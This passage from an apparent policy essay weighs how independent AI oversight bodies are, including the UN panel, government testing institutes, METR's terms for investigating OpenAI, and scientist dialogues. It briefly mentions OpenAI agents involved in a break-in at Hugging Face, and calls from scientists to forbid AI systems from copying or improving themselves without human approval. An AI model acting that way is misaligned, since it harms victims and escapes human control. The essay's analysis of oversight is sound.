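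The panel seems free to publish. The UN says it does not review or approve the panel's findings, whereas governments approve the summary of each major UN climate report line by line. Members also put out the September brief before anyone had edited it. States still have some power over the AI panel, because the Assembly may reconsider its terms in 2027. They also never agreed on its rules of procedure. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments settled for a vague resolution because they couldn't agree on more. So the panel's freedom depends partly on practices it has had less than a year to establish.

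The panel is separate from the AI for Good Global Commission, another UN-backed group, which first met in July 2026. Common Dreams reports that the head of Salesforce co-chairs the commission and that its members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic.

### Government institutes

Britain and the United States announced institutes for testing AI around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British one is part of the government's technology department and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one is part of the Commerce Department and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Taxpayers fund both. American law forbids federal officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, which is much stricter than the UN panel's rule.

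Their access to models has depended mostly on agreements that companies could refuse to sign. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let the British institute test their models before release, although the government had announced that they would. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that August, and in November the two institutes published a joint test of a new Anthropic model. The institutes cautioned readers not to conclude from the results that the model was safe.

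These institutes can learn things that an international panel can't, but they belong to governments with policies of their own. A civil servant who thinks a minister is neglecting the danger can say so inside the department but usually not in public. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also regulates exports. Tucker and colleagues criticise the department's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 as executive discretion without a statutory process. This power to shut down a company's product probably helps the institute's testers get access, but it also makes them harder to see as neutral.

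### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and lives mainly on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine what its agents had done. They set out their terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026):

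- Access. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits, spoke at some length with nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They could ask for more data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved.
- Money. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.
- Scope. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.
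- Publication. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. METR could always describe the terms of the visit and could state whether OpenAI had cut anything important.

The last term is the most valuable to readers. METR used it to state that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but METR would damage its own reputation by lying. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report to the company had more than 100.

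In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that METR depends on good relations with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is easy to believe because it was awkward for people whose work is valued for its independence. Readers can infer from it that any slant probably favours OpenAI, but not how large the slant is.

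Yet the investigators' criticism also got them more data. Their first visit was meant to be the only one, but they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps in later drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the second return visit, they received a much fuller set of records. A company that wants credit for an independent investigation has some reason to satisfy the investigators, at least while the public is watching.

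Invitations create another problem, which honest investigators can't solve. Suppose a company has ten serious incidents, and managers ignored warnings in three of them. It invites outsiders to investigate six, including only one of those three. The outsiders report accurately, but the public learns of ignored warnings in one case out of six, or 17%, when the true rate is 30%.

### The Federation and the *Bulletin* today

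The Federation of American Scientists now studies AI mostly where AI overlaps with the Federation's older subjects. Its March 2026 report, which the Future of Life Institute paid for, is part of a series on AI and global risks. The report's policy options include limits on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, a testing regime for AI in nuclear systems, and regular channels for reporting incidents. They do not include the ban on superintelligence that the Institute has called for. This suggests that the Institute did not dictate the conclusions, though a funder can influence a think tank just by choosing which subjects to fund.

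In 1945 the Federation's members had built the weapon they were talking about. Its present staff bring together people who know about AI and people who know about nuclear forces. Participants at the February meeting thought this was badly needed, since officials often don't understand the models well enough to write precise rules and developers often don't understand how nuclear command works. This work is useful, but it makes the Federation more an intermediary between the two groups than a source of firsthand testimony.

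The *Bulletin* considers AI, among other dangers, when it sets the Doomsday Clock. In January 2026 it moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago, chairs the board that sets the clock. In July he spoke in Rome at the end of a meeting of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Clarke (2026) quotes him in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* as calling AI "a technology we do not understand".

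The participants' Rome Declaration called for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command. It also called for preventing fully automated self-improvement by AI unless people could monitor and stop it. Less than two weeks later, company employees asked for something similar in "Pacing the Frontier". The two appeals partly support each other, because most people in Rome had no shares in an AI company. But company experts also attended the meeting, and an astrophysicist has to rely on people like them to learn about the newest models.

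### Talks with Chinese scientists

The closest thing to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began near Oxford in October 2023. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organises them. Leading participants have included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in China. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants recalled scientific cooperation in the Cold War and agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

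Singapore's government supports a similar exchange. Its media and technology regulator provided the secretariat for a meeting in May 2026 that led to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026). Contributors included Yao, two professors at Tsinghua University, the head of the Shanghai AI Lab and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They gave their views as individuals, as Pugwash participants did.

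Participants in both series publish what they agree on, so the public learns more than it did from early Pugwash. But an agreed text has to be acceptable to people who live under very different governments, and readers can't tell what they left out. A Chinese professor who signed a statement his government disliked could face much more serious consequences than losing a grant. Like the Soviet members of Pugwash, he may be more useful as a route to officials in his own country than as an independent judge of its AI. The dialogues' effect on policy in Beijing or Washington is probably as hard to establish now as Pugwash's influence was in 1972.

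### What access costs

| Body | Who supports it | Access to unreleased models | Who can hold findings back |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments, mainly Britain's | None of its own | Its writers |
| UN panel | Three governments and a private fund | None of its own | Its members |
| British and American institutes | Taxpayers | Mostly by agreement with companies | Companies, for trade secrets; governments, for their own staff |
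| METR at OpenAI | Donors, with free computing from OpenAI | Records and interviews, but not the main model | OpenAI, for anything not yet public |
| Federation of American Scientists | Donors, including the Future of Life Institute | None of its own | Its own staff |
| Dialogues with Chinese scientists | A nonprofit; in Singapore, the government | None of their own | Participants, who must agree on a text |

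The bodies with the most freedom to publish have the least new information. METR learned more about the break-in than the UN panel could have, but in return it gave OpenAI a veto over confidential details and had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The arrangement may well have been worth it, because without METR the public would have had only OpenAI's description of its agents' reasoning.

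These bodies overlap too much to count as separate sources. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and helps lead the dialogues with China. Sören Mindermann advised him on the safety report and was a lead writer of the Singapore document. The Future of Life Institute paid for the Federation's report and provided one of the coordinators in Singapore. These people may be right, and a small field has few experts to choose from. But when three of the bodies issue the same warning, a listener applying Goldman's test should ask how many people reached it independently.

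### Public computing power

Governments could give academics computers large enough to study advanced AI without a company's help. The United States began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced chips. That is enough for serious research on models whose weights are public, though xAI had already built a cluster of 100,000 comparable chips in 2024.

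Public money doesn't always remove the dependence. Nvidia and Microsoft donated tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing and services to the American pilot. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that national data centres may still use Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. More computing power also wouldn't let a professor look inside a model that Anthropic keeps private. Public computing would help outsiders discover general dangers for themselves, but they would still need permission to investigate a particular company.

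### Access by law

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of METR's report called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board. Congress funds the board, which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, can subpoena evidence and publishes its own findings. Airlines can't choose which crashes the board examines, so it doesn't have the selection problem that comes with METR's invitations.

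Even this board lets aircraft makers take part in its fact-finding, because nobody else knows their designs as well. A RAND study in 2000 warned that this could create conflicts of interest, but the board writes the conclusions itself. An AI investigator could likewise question OpenAI's engineers without giving OpenAI control of the report.

The European Union has taken steps towards creating such a body. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models to evaluate them, and to fine companies that refuse. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations, including members of a scientific panel created under the AI Act. Panel members may not be employed by, or under contract to, a company that provides AI systems or models, and they must declare their own interests and those of close relatives. The first rule excludes many of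 the people who know frontier models best, but the power to demand access could partly make up for this.

The power is only four months old, so the best evidence comes from another European law, which has required large social media platforms to give researchers access to public data since 2023. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The Commission did enforce the law, but researchers had waited more than two years, long enough for several generations of AI models.

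### Levies and public funding

Matias argues in *Strange Stability* that people who evaluate AI should have stable middle-class jobs in government, nonprofits, universities and auditing firms, as people who test medicines and cars do. He admits that he is also arguing for funding for people like himself. A levy on AI companies could pay for such jobs without letting any company choose its own evaluator. A levy of 0.1% on investment in AI data centres, which the Federation puts at $400 billion, would raise $400 million, about a thousand times the value of the computing that OpenAI gave METR.

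One danger is that an industry can influence how its fees are used even when they are compulsory, as happened in American drug regulation. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that now cover most of the cost of federal drug reviews, and in return the Food and Drug Administration accepted deadlines for its decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

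The Health Effects Institute in Boston is a more encouraging case. It has studied air pollution since 1980, funded about equally by carmakers and the US government. When industry groups attacked two studies linking fine particles to early deaths, the institute arranged for independent researchers to reanalyse the data. In 2000 they largely confirmed the findings, which supported stricter rules for the institute's own funders. The case shows that industry funding need not determine the result when no single company controls the money, though one case can't prove that joint funding always works.

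### Disclosure and selling shares

Publishing experts' interests is the easiest remedy. Tucker and colleagues recommend following the European Medicines Agency, which puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. If the UN panel had done this from the start, readers would not have had to learn about its members' ties from a journalist. But in the experiment with the jar of coins, people who knew about an adviser's incentive still didn't discount the advice enough. Matias adds that in the nuclear era, conflict-of-interest policies ended up protecting well-connected experts from accountability.

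Tucker and colleagues therefore also want a standing committee that can require members to recuse themselves. If the UN panel had applied such a rule to its brief on OpenAI, Barral and Nickel might have had to leave the discussion because their employers compete with OpenAI. The panel would have kept 38 members but lost two of the few with current experience inside a frontier company. It could keep most of the benefit of their experience by letting them answer questions and then having them leave before the others agreed on the conclusions.

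Selling shares removes a financial stake more completely. The American government sometimes lets officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell investments to avoid a conflict of interest. A similar rule could help AI researchers who move to an outside evaluator. It would do little for an Anthropic employee who can't sell their shares until 2027. It also wouldn't remove the hope of returning to a frontier company, which may matter more to a 30-year-old evaluator than the shares do.
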